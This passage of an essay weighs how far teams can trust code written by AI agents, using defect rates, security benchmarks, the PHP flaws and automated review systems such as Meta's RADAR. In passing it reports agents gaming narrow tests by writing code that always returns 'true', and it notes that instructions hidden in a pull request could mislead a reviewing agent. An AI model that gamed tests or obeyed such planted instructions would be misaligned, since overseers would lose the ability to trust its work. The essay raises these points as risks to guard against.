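The last row assumes that failures happen independently and that each loses exactly 400 requests. To keep its average loss within the budget after doubling its output, the shop would have to cut its failure rate from 3% to below 1.9%, or reduce the average loss per failure from 400 requests to 250, which gradual releases could achieve. If the shop does neither and follows Google's rules, it will have to stop most releases and will lose some of the speed it gained from agents.

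By November 2026, AI models were finding security flaws faster than bank staff could safely repair them. Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that a spokesperson for US senator Mark Warner linked that month's bank outages, and one at the National Security Agency, to mistakes in installing the repairs. Bank of America had 3,000 of its own staff and 1,000 contractors fixing flaws that an Anthropic model had found. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that teams didn't always have time to test every update fully, because attackers could exploit the known flaws in the meantime.

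These outages didn't require any AI-written code. AI increased the number of urgent changes, and there was less time to test each one. For the shop, the failure rate would rise above 3% while the number of changes doubled.

Open-source projects show a milder pattern. Xia and Miller found that when agents' share of a project's code was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a commit was a fix were about 8% higher the following month. If 20% of commits had been fixes, that would raise the share to about 21%. Fixes also became a larger share of people's own commits, so agents weren't making all of the extra fixes. This doesn't show that agents caused the increase, because a fast-growing project might use more agents and also need more fixes.

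### Whether the remaining defects are acceptable

Consistent with premise 4, the defects left in merged AI-written code are roughly comparable to those human programmers leave, at least for ordinary defects in the open-source projects researchers have studied. Agents' merged code probably needs somewhat more fixes than human code, perhaps one and a half times as many, but the size of the gap depends on the method, and some analyses find no gap.

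Human teams differ from one another by more than that. In DORA's 2024 survey, the worst group's change failure rate was about eight times the best group's. A team with good tests and careful reviewers could therefore use agents and still release fewer defects than a careless team of people. Review seems to matter especially. Xia and Miller found that for every additional ten percentage points of pull requests that a project merged without review, agent-written lines were changed about 6% faster relative to human-written lines.

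The comparison counts only the defects that someone found, so it would favour agents if their mistakes were harder to notice. It also provides little information about severity, and the carmaker's records suggest that defects can become more serious without becoming more common. Most of the code came from 2025 agents. Newer agents probably make fewer mistakes on the same tasks, but developers now give them more tasks and harder ones.

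Even if agents are as reliable as human programmers, a project may end up with more defects than it can tolerate. The online shop could merge agents' changes that are as reliable as its programmers' and still exceed its error budget because there are twice as many changes.

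## Security flaws and why average error rates understate them

A *security flaw*, or vulnerability, is a defect that someone can deliberately use to steal data, damage a system or take control of it. Ordinary error rates measure *accidental failures*, which happen during normal use, so a defect triggered only by a rare input rarely causes one. In an *adversarial failure*, an attacker looks for the harmful input and sends it on purpose. The frequency of adversarial failures depends on whether someone finds the input and has a reason to use it, and hardly at all on how rare the input is in normal use.

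### One missing check

Suppose the online shop shows each order on a page whose web address ends in the order number. The program displays the order with that number, including the delivery address, but never checks that it belongs to the person asking. Customers reach the page by clicking a link to their own order, so perhaps one request in a billion contains someone else's order number by accident. At 3 million requests every four weeks, that would happen about once in 26 years.

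An attacker can change the order number on the first visit, see a stranger's address, and then request every other order in the same way. The shop's usual safeguards do little to stop this. The theft doesn't count against the shop's error budget, because the server records each stolen page as a success. Sending a release to 5% of visitors first limits accidental failures, but an attacker can wait for the full release. Restoring the old code stops further theft but doesn't recover the addresses.

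An attacker also needs only one flaw. If each merged change has an independent chance of 1 in 1,000 of adding a usable flaw, the chance of at least one after 1,000 changes is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

After 6,000 changes it is 99.8%.

### How often models write known kinds of flaw

The best-known figure comes from Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2025), which found a known kind of security flaw in 45% of code samples from more than 100 models. In each of the 80 tasks, the model had to fill a gap in a function, using a comment that described the missing code. The gap could be filled safely or unsafely, and the request didn't mention security. The tasks covered four kinds of flaw in four programming languages, and Veracode checked the results with its own scanner.

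The latest update, Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), found flaws in 44% of samples. The averages for each kind of flaw have also barely changed; the 2026 averages come from Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026).

| Kind of flaw | What an attacker can do | Safe in 2025 | Safe in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | Break outdated encryption | 86% | 87% |
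| SQL injection | Enter text that the database treats as a command | 80% | 83% |
| Cross-site scripting | Enter text that runs as code in another visitor's browser | 14% | 15% |
| Log injection | Enter text that forges entries in the program's records | 12% | 12% |

The overall figure depends heavily on which flaws the test covers. About 85% of the 2026 samples would have been safe if the test had covered only cryptography and SQL injection, compared with about 14% if it had covered only cross-site scripting and log injection. The four rates for 2026 average 49%, but the headline figure for safe code is 56%. Each kind of flaw has the same number of tasks, so the headline figure presumably uses a different weighting or set of models.

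Veracode attributes the contrast to missing context. The same safe way to build a database command works everywhere, so a model can learn to use it every time. To prevent cross-site scripting, a programmer has to know which data came from users, which is often unclear from a single function. A coding agent could search the rest of the repository for the answer, but Veracode tested models without such tools.

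The company also benefits from alarming results, and its press release recommends several of its own products. The company didn't check whether the code worked. Its scores are more useful for comparisons over time, and they show little progress among the best models. GPT-5 Mini wrote safe code in 72% of tasks in October 2025, while GPT-5.5, the leader in July 2026, did so in 68%.

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, tested complete coding agents and ran attacks against the finished programs. They started with 150 real flaws. For each one, they removed the code that had contained it and asked an agent to rewrite that code from a description of what it should do. They did this at three sizes, from single functions to large parts of a project, for a total of 450 tasks.

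Six agents, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote working code in 74% to 91% of the tasks. Their code both worked and withstood the attacks in only 16% to 25% of the tasks. About 72% of GPT-5.6 Sol's working solutions were vulnerable.

Those rates would be far too high as estimates for ordinary code, because every task offered a chance to introduce a serious flaw, and the selection of public flaws favoured large projects and flaws that took many lines to repair. Several of the researchers also work on Alibaba's Qwen models. One of those models was included in the test and was used to help write it, though its results were mid-range.

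Success rates varied widely by type of flaw. Agents avoided memory errors, such as reading beyond the end of a list, in 34% of attempts, but avoided revealing information they should have withheld in less than 1%. Wu and colleagues suggest that careful programming includes memory checks anyway, whereas rules about who may see what are policies that the request never stated. The shop's order page needs such a rule, and agents got access control right in 18% of attempts.

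### Whether people write safer code

Neither test includes a human score. The original code would score zero on Wu and colleagues' benchmark, because every task comes from a flaw that had got into a real project.

Two older studies compared models with people and found the models no worse, or only slightly worse. Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2023), in *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, gave Copilot the code leading up to places where programmers had introduced a flaw. Copilot repeated the flaw about a third of the time and wrote the corrected version about a quarter of the time. This comparison also favours the model, because it included only cases where the programmers had introduced a flaw.

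Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2023) avoided that problem in *Lost at C*, an experiment on 58 student programmers. Those with an AI assistant produced serious security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than those without one. Both studies tested tools that completed code as a person typed, so they are weak evidence about current agents. Xia and Miller's newer comparison of merged code counts security fixes together with other corrections, so it can't settle the question.

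Even at equal flaw rates, a project that merges more changes gives attackers more flaws to find.

### Tests, reminders and scanners

A typical test of the shop's order page logs in as a customer, opens that customer's order and checks the details. This test passes whether or not the page checks who owns the order. To expose the flaw, someone has to write a test that requests another customer's order and passes only if the shop refuses. Programmers usually test what the software should do, and listing everything it should refuse to do is much harder.

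Wu and colleagues describe an agent that tested its code extensively but still missed a security flaw. Kimi K3 had to write a service that imports uploaded archives. It wrote 33 checks of its own, and found and fixed a problem with damaged files. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four hidden security tests, because it read the uploads with a setting that treats their contents as safe. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the same library with its safe setting.

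Asking for secure code helps. The researchers reran four agents with one extra sentence asking for secure code free of plausible vulnerabilities.

| Agent | Working and secure without the reminder | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |

The reminder changed the share of working code by at most about three percentage points, so a team loses little by adding it to its standing instructions. But even with it, 47% of GPT-5.6 Sol's working solutions were vulnerable, and it hardly reduced information leaks. A specific rule, such as "customers may see only their own orders", should help more with leaks because it puts the policy in the request.

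Giving an agent more time to revise its code is less promising. The current version of *DualGauge* (2025), another benchmark that tests function and security together, compared two agents, both using GPT-5.4. OpenHands did worse than Codex on both measures, and the gap was wider on the Python problems where OpenHands had revised its code. It tended to write its own tests and submit the code once they passed.

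Veracode counted flaws with a scanner, so a team that ran the same scanner and repaired everything it reported would remove those flaws before release. However, the company chose kinds of flaw that its scanner detects reliably, so its figures don't show how many others a scanner would miss. A scanner can recognise user text in a database command, for example, but it has no general way to determine which customer owns an order.

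A second model may succeed on some tasks where the first fails. In Wu and colleagues' results, at least one of the six agents produced a working and secure solution to 44% of the tasks, compared with 25% for the best agent alone. A team would still have to recognise which solution was secure, and no agent solved the other 56% securely.

### How AI changed the search for flaws in PHP

PHP is a programming language used by about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the flaws were more than a decade old, so they predate coding agents.

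Outside auditors had noticed one of these defects in 2024. The PHP Foundation, quoted in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026), said it was not fixed after the audit because every proposed fix risked breaking other software, the few engineers with the necessary knowledge were busy, and nobody knew how an attacker could use the defect to run code.

In August 2026 the security firm Calif found security flaws in PHP with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google's security company Wiz found the same flaws independently some weeks later, also with AI models. Calif said it had used only generally available models and no special tools, but thought that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the choice of model. Attackers with similar knowledge could have done the same.

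Some attackers started exploiting the flaws before they were patched. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October. The attackers may have found the flaws themselves or stolen the details, according to Whittaker. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the release. The mass break-ins that many expected had not happened by late October, and the security commentator Adrian Sanabria had seen attacks on decoy servers but no evidence of a real breach. Both flaws were very hard to exploit, so an easier one might have done far more damage.

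In a hypothetical case, attackers have a 2% chance each year of finding a particular flaw, which gives them an 82% chance of missing it for ten years. If AI makes searching easier and raises the yearly chance to 20%, the chance of missing it for ten years falls to 11%.

Repair time also becomes more important. Suppose defenders find the flaw first but need two months to release a fix, roughly as long as PHP took. The chance that attackers find it during those two months rises from 0.3% to 3.7%. Defenders can search more cheaply too, but they benefit only if they can fix what they find. Whittaker notes that the PHP Foundation is receiving more bug reports but has about the same number of contributors as before.

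### What this means for old and new code

Years of use without a security incident are now weaker evidence that old code is safe, because searching for flaws took much more expert time during most of those years. Teams may also have lists of old defects they never fixed because nobody could see how to exploit them. The PHP case suggests that they should reconsider any that outsiders can reach.

Old code is often hard to repair. PHP's developers no longer support version 8.1 or anything older, although they made an exception for some of those versions in October. Sanabria points out that PHP also runs in twelve-year-old home routers, which many owners will never update. Quick repairs are also risky. Rushed security updates reportedly contributed to outages at banks in November.

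Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 sometimes reproduced a project's original code from memory, including its original flaw. Attackers can search a new release for flaws as soon as they can obtain it, but the team has the code first. It can use a model to find flaws before anyone depends on the code, when they are easiest to fix. A team that uses agents to write more code therefore has good reason to spend some of the time it saves on this search.

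### Projects with nothing to steal

Many ordinary projects hold no sensitive data or have no public access, and the owners of some of them can ignore attackers. For example, an outsider has no way to supply input to an analyst's script that reads the company's own sales figures on one laptop. Sanabria similarly considers PHP in internal devices a low risk as long as untrusted networks can't reach them.

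A website isn't safe just because it holds no sensitive data. PHP (2026) warned that every PHP installation answering web requests was at risk, so a public recipe site would be as exposed as an online shop. An attacker who took over its server could use it to send spam or attack other computers. Careful checks of the site's own code wouldn't have prevented this, because one demonstrated attack worked before any of that code ran.

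An internal tool can be vulnerable even if it has no public web address. It might open files that customers send by email, which lets outsiders choose its input. It might also store passwords for the company's other systems, so an attacker who controlled the tool could reach the data in those systems.

It is therefore more useful to ask whether an untrusted person can supply any of the program's input, directly or through a file. If nobody untrusted can, the team can treat the program's defects as causes of accidental failure and rely on ordinary error rates. The team has to ask again whenever someone connects the program to something new.

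## When code can be trusted without full verification

Trusting code means deciding to rely on it for a stated use without fully verifying it. An online shop might trust an agent's change to its picture page as soon as the tests pass, but not trust the same agent's change to refunds until an engineer has read it. In each case, the team only has to judge whether another check is likely to save more than it costs, not whether the code is free of defects.

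### When another check is worth its cost

A team should add a check when

(chance that a defect remains) × (chance that the check finds it) × (loss avoided) > cost of the check.

Suppose 3% of changes still contain a defect after the tests, a reviewer finds half of those defects, and a review takes $40 of an engineer's time. If a defect in the picture page would cost the shop $500, the review is worth

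0.03 × 0.5 × $500 = $7.50,

so the team should skip it. If a defect in the payment code would cost $200,000, the review is worth $3,000 and the team should do it. The two sides balance at a loss of about $2,700.

A second reviewer is worth less than the first. About 1.5% of the changes that pass the first review are defective, so another $40 review that finds half of those defects pays for itself only if a missed defect would cost more than about $5,300. The real threshold is probably higher, because two reviewers tend to miss the same defects.

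Birgitta Böckeler (2025), in *I still care about the code*, an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, weighs three similar factors without putting numbers on them: the impact of something going wrong, its probability, and its detectability, meaning how likely the team is to catch it. Impact and probability match the loss and the chance of a defect in the formula. Detectability is broader than the formula's second term because it covers every safeguard the team has, not just the check it is considering.

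That difference matters most for silent failures. The shop's tax-rounding mistake could cost a lot before anyone noticed it, but a reviewer who doesn't know what the accountant agreed to is unlikely to catch it, so the $40 review isn't worth buying. A five-minute question to the accountant would be a much better check.

### Where the calculation fails

Few teams know the chance that a defect remains, but they can still use the formula if they can estimate a range for that chance. If it is between 0.5% and 10%, the $40 review is a waste when a defect would cost less than $800 and worthwhile when it would cost more than $16,000. The team needs a better estimate only when the potential loss falls between those amounts.

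Averages are a bad guide to harm that nobody can undo. Suppose each change to the shop's database code has a 1 in 100,000 chance of permanently erasing every order, at a cost of $2 million. A $40 review that finds half of such defects saves only $10 on average, so under the formula the team should skip it. Over 10,000 changes, the shop would save $400,000 on reviews but run a nearly 10% risk of losing all its orders. A large company could absorb that loss, but a small one might have to close. The formula also ignores who bears the loss, and the shop's savings don't help a customer whose address has leaked. For harm of this kind, a team should first set a limit on its probability, as safety standards do, and only then consider cost. The team can often make the harm reversible instead, for example by keeping backups that the agent has no permission to delete.

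The calculation also treats each change separately, although one mistake can affect many changes. Suppose an agent makes 100 changes a month, and a defect in any of them costs $500. If the defects are independent, a 3% defect rate means about three failures a month, which the team can repair one at a time. If the agent instead has a 3% chance of misreading a standing instruction and getting all 100 changes wrong, the average is still three a month, but the failures arrive together and cost at least $50,000. Reading just one of the 100 changes is then worth

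0.03 × 0.5 × $50,000 = $750,

a hundred times the earlier figure, because the mistake a reviewer finds in one change is in all the others too.

### Whether a coding agent is like a compiler

Programmers rarely read the machine code that a compiler produces. Steve Troughton-Smith, an app developer, expects them to stop reading model-written code too, because "these agents are the new compilers" (quoted in Manton Reece, *Read the code*, 2026). Reece replies that compilers are deterministic and don't make decisions about an app's design.

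Compilers don't have to choose between interpretations of an instruction, partly because a programming language gives each valid statement a meaning that the compiler must preserve. An English instruction such as "Round the tax to the nearest cent" doesn't specify whether to round the tax on each item or on the whole order, so an agent has to choose.

A compiler also turns the same source into the same machine code when the settings are the same, so tests of one build are good evidence about the next. Böckeler calls language models "inferrers" because they lack this repeatability, and suspects that a model constrained enough to be predictable would lose much of its usefulness.

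Programmers have used the leading compilers for decades on vast amounts of code, and compiler defects are rare enough that when a program fails, programmers normally look for the mistake in its source code. Coding agents, by contrast, still leave defects in several percent of their changes, and their suppliers replace the models several times a year.

A strong set of tests can partly make up for the variability of an agent's output. An agent may write a function differently each time, but the version the team merges stays the same, so the team can test it without caring how the agent produced it. Osmani (2026) takes this view in *The Code Nobody Reads*. Engineers can't certify a language model the way they certified older code generators, so trust has to come from the checks around it.

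This works best when the right answers are already available. If an agent rewrites the shop's tax module to make it faster, the team can run a million past orders through both versions and compare the results. It works less well for a new feature, where someone who understands the requirement has to write the tests or at least read them. Böckeler's personal minimum is to keep up with the test code.

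Meta treats code changes made by repeatable tools differently from those written by language models. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that merges some changes without human review. Engineers can approve a program once if it makes a fully specified change throughout the codebase, such as renaming a function, and RADAR then doesn't need to review the program's changes individually. RADAR does assess every change that a language model writes.

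Philip Su, a software engineer who used to work at OpenAI, makes a comparison with chess in the newsletter The Software Leadership Workshop. He argues that it would be ridiculous to have a human master check every move of a program that can beat the world's best players. But people trust chess programs because they have won a great many games under exact rules, and each result was clear within hours. A defect in the shop's tax calculation may take months to appear. An agent can also misunderstand what the shop wants, a risk that chess programs don't have because the rules define winning.

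### What a clean record proves

If an agent's last 300 changes were all correct, the rule of three puts its error rate at no more than about 1%. The limit can be much higher for the next change:

| What the team learns about the 300 changes | Upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| All were similar to the next task, and any defect would have shown by now | 1% |
| Only half of any defects would have shown by now | 2% |
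| The supplier replaced the model after the first 200 | 3% |
| Only 30 involved tax, and the next task does | 10% |

Meta's rules for RADAR deal with some of these problems. Many of the changes made by Meta's agents come from *runbooks*, stored instructions for one narrow kind of task, such as deleting unused code. RADAR merges a runbook's changes without human review only if the runbook has a minimum number of merged changes and has gone 60 days with no production incidents, few reversals and few rejections by reviewers. Each runbook has its own record, so success at deleting unused code doesn't count toward a different task. But 60 days isn't always long enough to reveal a defect. The one behind Microsoft's November outage ran for more than three months before it caused any trouble.

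A good record can also make people careless. Willison (2026), in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, describes trusting Claude Code more as it keeps getting straightforward jobs right. Willison sees a risk of "normalization of deviance", in which people get used to skipping a precaution because nothing has gone wrong yet. The record may even look better once a team checks less carefully, because the team finds fewer defects.

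Most companies don't have a usable record. In the LeadDev survey that Kerner reports, only 22% of respondents said their organisation tracks escaped defects. A team that doesn't track them can't tell how many of its merged changes were correct.

Evidence from using the program itself can be easier to obtain. Willison points out that an agent can now produce a repository with good documentation and thorough tests in half an hour, so these no longer show that anyone took care with it. Willison would rather know that someone has used the program every day for two weeks. That record is short, but it covers the code the team is about to rely on, and it stays valid when the supplier changes the model.

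### How teams decide what to read

In the LeadDev survey, 82% of respondents said that developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. Many of these reviews are shallow, though. About 58% said they understand a change's purpose but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests.

Public projects show less human review. Amplifying's *Autonomy* (2026), an index of agents' activity on GitHub, found that 44% of merged agent pull requests had no human reviewer in the 30 days to 5 June 2026. In the 30 days to 14 August, Amplifying put the share at 55%. The samples contained only 230 and 268 pull requests, so each figure could be off by about six percentage points. The rise is a little larger than chance would usually produce, but the results for individual agents moved in both directions:

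| Agent | Had a human reviewer, May–June | Had a human reviewer, July–August |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 88% | 71% |
| GitHub Copilot | 78% | 80% |
| Devin | 42% | 32% |
| OpenAI Codex | 39% | 32% |
| Claude Code | 33% | 44% |

These percentages cover repositories that belong to an organisation or have at least 10 stars, including many small projects. They also don't count times when someone read the code but left no trace on GitHub. For example, a developer who works alone may read an agent's code carefully before opening the pull request, and have nobody else to review it.

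**Review by risk.** Many teams try to focus their review on changes where a mistake would do the most harm. Harjot Gill, chief executive of CodeRabbit, told Kerner that an engineer who owns the area should review changes to payments, access rules, database structure and shared interfaces, regardless of who wrote them. CodeRabbit itself merges most low-risk changes without human review. But 68% of the LeadDev respondents said that reviewers don't consistently know which changes need a closer look.

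Reviewers also want more explanation from an agent than from a person, even for low-risk changes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers whether they would accept a change without further explanation if it had passed automatic checks. For a low-risk cleanup, about 86% were willing if a person had written it and 74% if AI had. For documentation, the figures were 85% and 67%.

RADAR sorts changes by risk automatically. Fixed rules first exclude some areas, including code that affects financial reporting. A statistical model then predicts how likely each change is to cause an incident, and a language model reads the code. Approval requires the language model to have a confidence of at least 8 out of 10 and find no sign of risk. Approved changes from agents wait for a set period, during which a person can still reject them.

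Trusted runbooks can use this route for the 50% of changes with the lowest predicted risk, while the default for human-written changes is 5%. Meta therefore gives some agents more freedom than it gives its own engineers. This makes sense because a runbook repeats one narrow task, while engineers make many different kinds of changes.

By May 2026, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. The changes it reviewed caused incidents a fiftieth as often as other changes, and engineers reverted them a third as often. Most of that difference could arise because RADAR deliberately picks safe changes. In an example from Adams and colleagues, the 10% of changes with the highest predicted risk include 60% of those that cause incidents. A change in that group would be more than 13 times as likely to cause an incident as one outside it, regardless of who reviewed it. Better evidence comes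 from what happened when Meta raised a limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues saw no loss of safety afterwards, although other things may have changed at the same time.

A team can also review a random sample of the changes it would otherwise merge unread. If it merges 240 low-risk changes a month, reviewing 24 of them costs $960, compared with $9,600 for all of them. This prevents few failures, because about nine tenths of the defects are outside the sample, so it is mainly useful as a warning that the defect rate has risen. If the rate rises to 10% after a model update, and reviewers find half the defects in the changes they read, the team has about a 70% chance of finding at least one in the first month.

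Staged release with automatic rollback reduces the loss in the formula. Suppose a defect in the checkout would cost $50,000, which makes a review worth $750. If the shop first releases the change to 5% of visitors, and its monitoring restores the old version before anyone else sees the fault, the loss falls to $2,500 and the review is worth $37.50, slightly less than it costs. But monitoring that only counts error messages would miss a wrong tax amount, so that defect would reach everyone and the review would still be worth $750.

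StrongDM's team, which forbids human code review, found early on that ordinary tests weren't enough. McCarthy reports that agents passed narrow tests by writing code that always returned "true". The team now keeps scenarios that describe what users should be able to do, often outside the codebase, and a language model judges how often the software would satisfy them. Agents also built working imitations of Slack, Google Docs and other services that StrongDM's software connects to, so the team can run thousands of scenarios an hour.

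An imitation that differs from the real service could hide the same defect in every run. According to Willison, StrongDM reduces this risk by requiring its imitations to work with popular public software libraries for the real services. The method is also expensive. McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 per engineer per day on models. At $1,000 a day, writing and checking together cost $100 a change for an engineer who merges ten changes a day and $20 a change for one who merges 50, compared with $40 for a single review.

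### Developers who have stopped reading, and those who insist on it

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues against mandatory human review. Developers at large companies spend 10% to 15% of their working hours reviewing code. When an agent submits hundreds of lines, reviewers tend to approve them because they look right and the tests pass. That approval provides little assurance, and the review queue gets longer as agents write more code. Monperrus proposes having a separate agent review most changes and reserving human review for high-risk changes, new designs and regulated code.

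The criticism of hurried human review is convincing, but Monperrus offers no new experiment to show that agents can take over. A longer draft of the paper says it is an open question whether one agent can reliably find defects in another's code. It also acknowledges that an attacker could hide instructions to the reviewing agent in a pull request, and that nobody has a complete defence against this.

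Osmani describes how Anthropic combines human and automatic review. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged about eight times as much code a day as in 2024. An automatic reviewer reads nearly every pull request, and the share that receive substantial comments has risen from 16% to 54% since it was introduced. A person still approves each merge but decides how closely to read the code. When Anthropic looked back at past incidents on its claude.ai service, it found that the automatic reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible, while the rest would have passed both kinds of review. Osmani, who helps build a coding tool and says he is not neutral, concludes that nobody has to read every line as long as someone is responsible for the decision to release each change.

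By May 2026, Willison no longer reviewed every line of code, even in production software. In an earlier post, quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), Willison says engineers must deliver code that works and include proof that it does. The two views are compatible, because a test can show that code works without anyone reading it. Willison compares the agent to another team in a large company. If that team supplies an image-resizing service, its users read the instructions, try it on some images and look at the code only if something goes wrong. The comparison makes Willison uneasy, because Claude Code, unlike a human team, has no reputation to protect.

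Martin (2026) writes in *Human PR Review Is Next* that it isn't safe to stop reading code, but follows a rule of never reading it in order to build the tests, limits and monitoring that would make it safe to stop.

Other developers refuse to trust unreviewed code. Mitchell Hashimoto, who co-founded the software company HashiCorp, writes, "Please don't ever ship AI-written code without a thorough manual review" (quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*). Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, uses AI to write code but takes responsibility for every line. William Angel accepts unread code in prototypes, but asks in *The AI Tarpit* (2026) when not reading the code becomes losing control of it.

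The best argument for reading an agent's code is that developers learn how it works, not that they catch defects. The programming site threedots.tech points out that people who write code by hand already have this knowledge, while those who receive it from an agent have to build it afterwards. They need it most when the program fails. Böckeler asks developers to imagine being on call and to consider when they would be happy to release a change of 1,000 or 5,000 lines.

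This benefit fits into the decision rule as a smaller loss. Suppose a review finds no defects at all, but the reviewer can repair a failure in one hour instead of four. If 3% of changes to the checkout cause a failure, and each hour without a checkout costs $10,000, the review is worth

0.03 × 3 × $10,000 = $900.

It is worth $4.50 for the picture page, at $50 an hour. The argument for reading the code is therefore strong for the checkout but weak for the picture page. It would be weaker for both if agents could diagnose failures as quickly as someone who knew the code.

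### Who is accountable when a defect causes harm

LeadDev asked its survey respondents who is accountable for how a change behaves in use when one agent writes it, another reviews it and an automatic system merges it. Of the respondents, 48% chose the person who requested the change and 14% chose the person who approved it. No answer got a majority, so a company that hasn't decided in advance who is accountable can expect a dispute after a failure.

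The model's supplier is unlikely to pay for an agent's mistakes. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) analysed 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools. Such documents disclaim warranties, meaning the supplier doesn't promise the code will work. They only sometimes offer to cover certain claims, and those offers have conditions. If an agent's rounding mistake overcharges the shop's customers, the shop will probably have to pay the refunds.

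Requiring a person to approve every change doesn't fully settle who is to blame. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a confident but misleading security report, which a developer approves without checking. If attackers later break in, it is hard to say whether the developer, the company or the agent's supplier is liable. The paper still leaves the final decision to merge to a person, so that someone has always authorised it.

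Monperrus replies that companies already let automatic tests block or allow a release, and no named person answers for each result. But someone chose those tests and decided what passing them would permit. A company can assign accountability for unread code in the same way. RADAR may merge up to 2,000 changes a day from a single runbook, too many for anyone to consider carefully. One engineer can still be accountable for letting that runbook merge its changes unread, watching the results and withdrawing permission when they get worse.

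An engineer who investigates a failure in an agent's code will need good records. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that normal review assumes colleagues can question the author later, which they can't do once an agent's session has ended. The team can store the request, the model's version and the test results with each change, so that the engineer can at least see what the agent was asked to do and what the checks covered.

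Accountability reduces future defects only if it has consequences. CodeRabbit tracks the defects that each of its engineers introduces, including through agents. Engineers who release risky changes without asking for a review must then have a person review their changes until their record improves.
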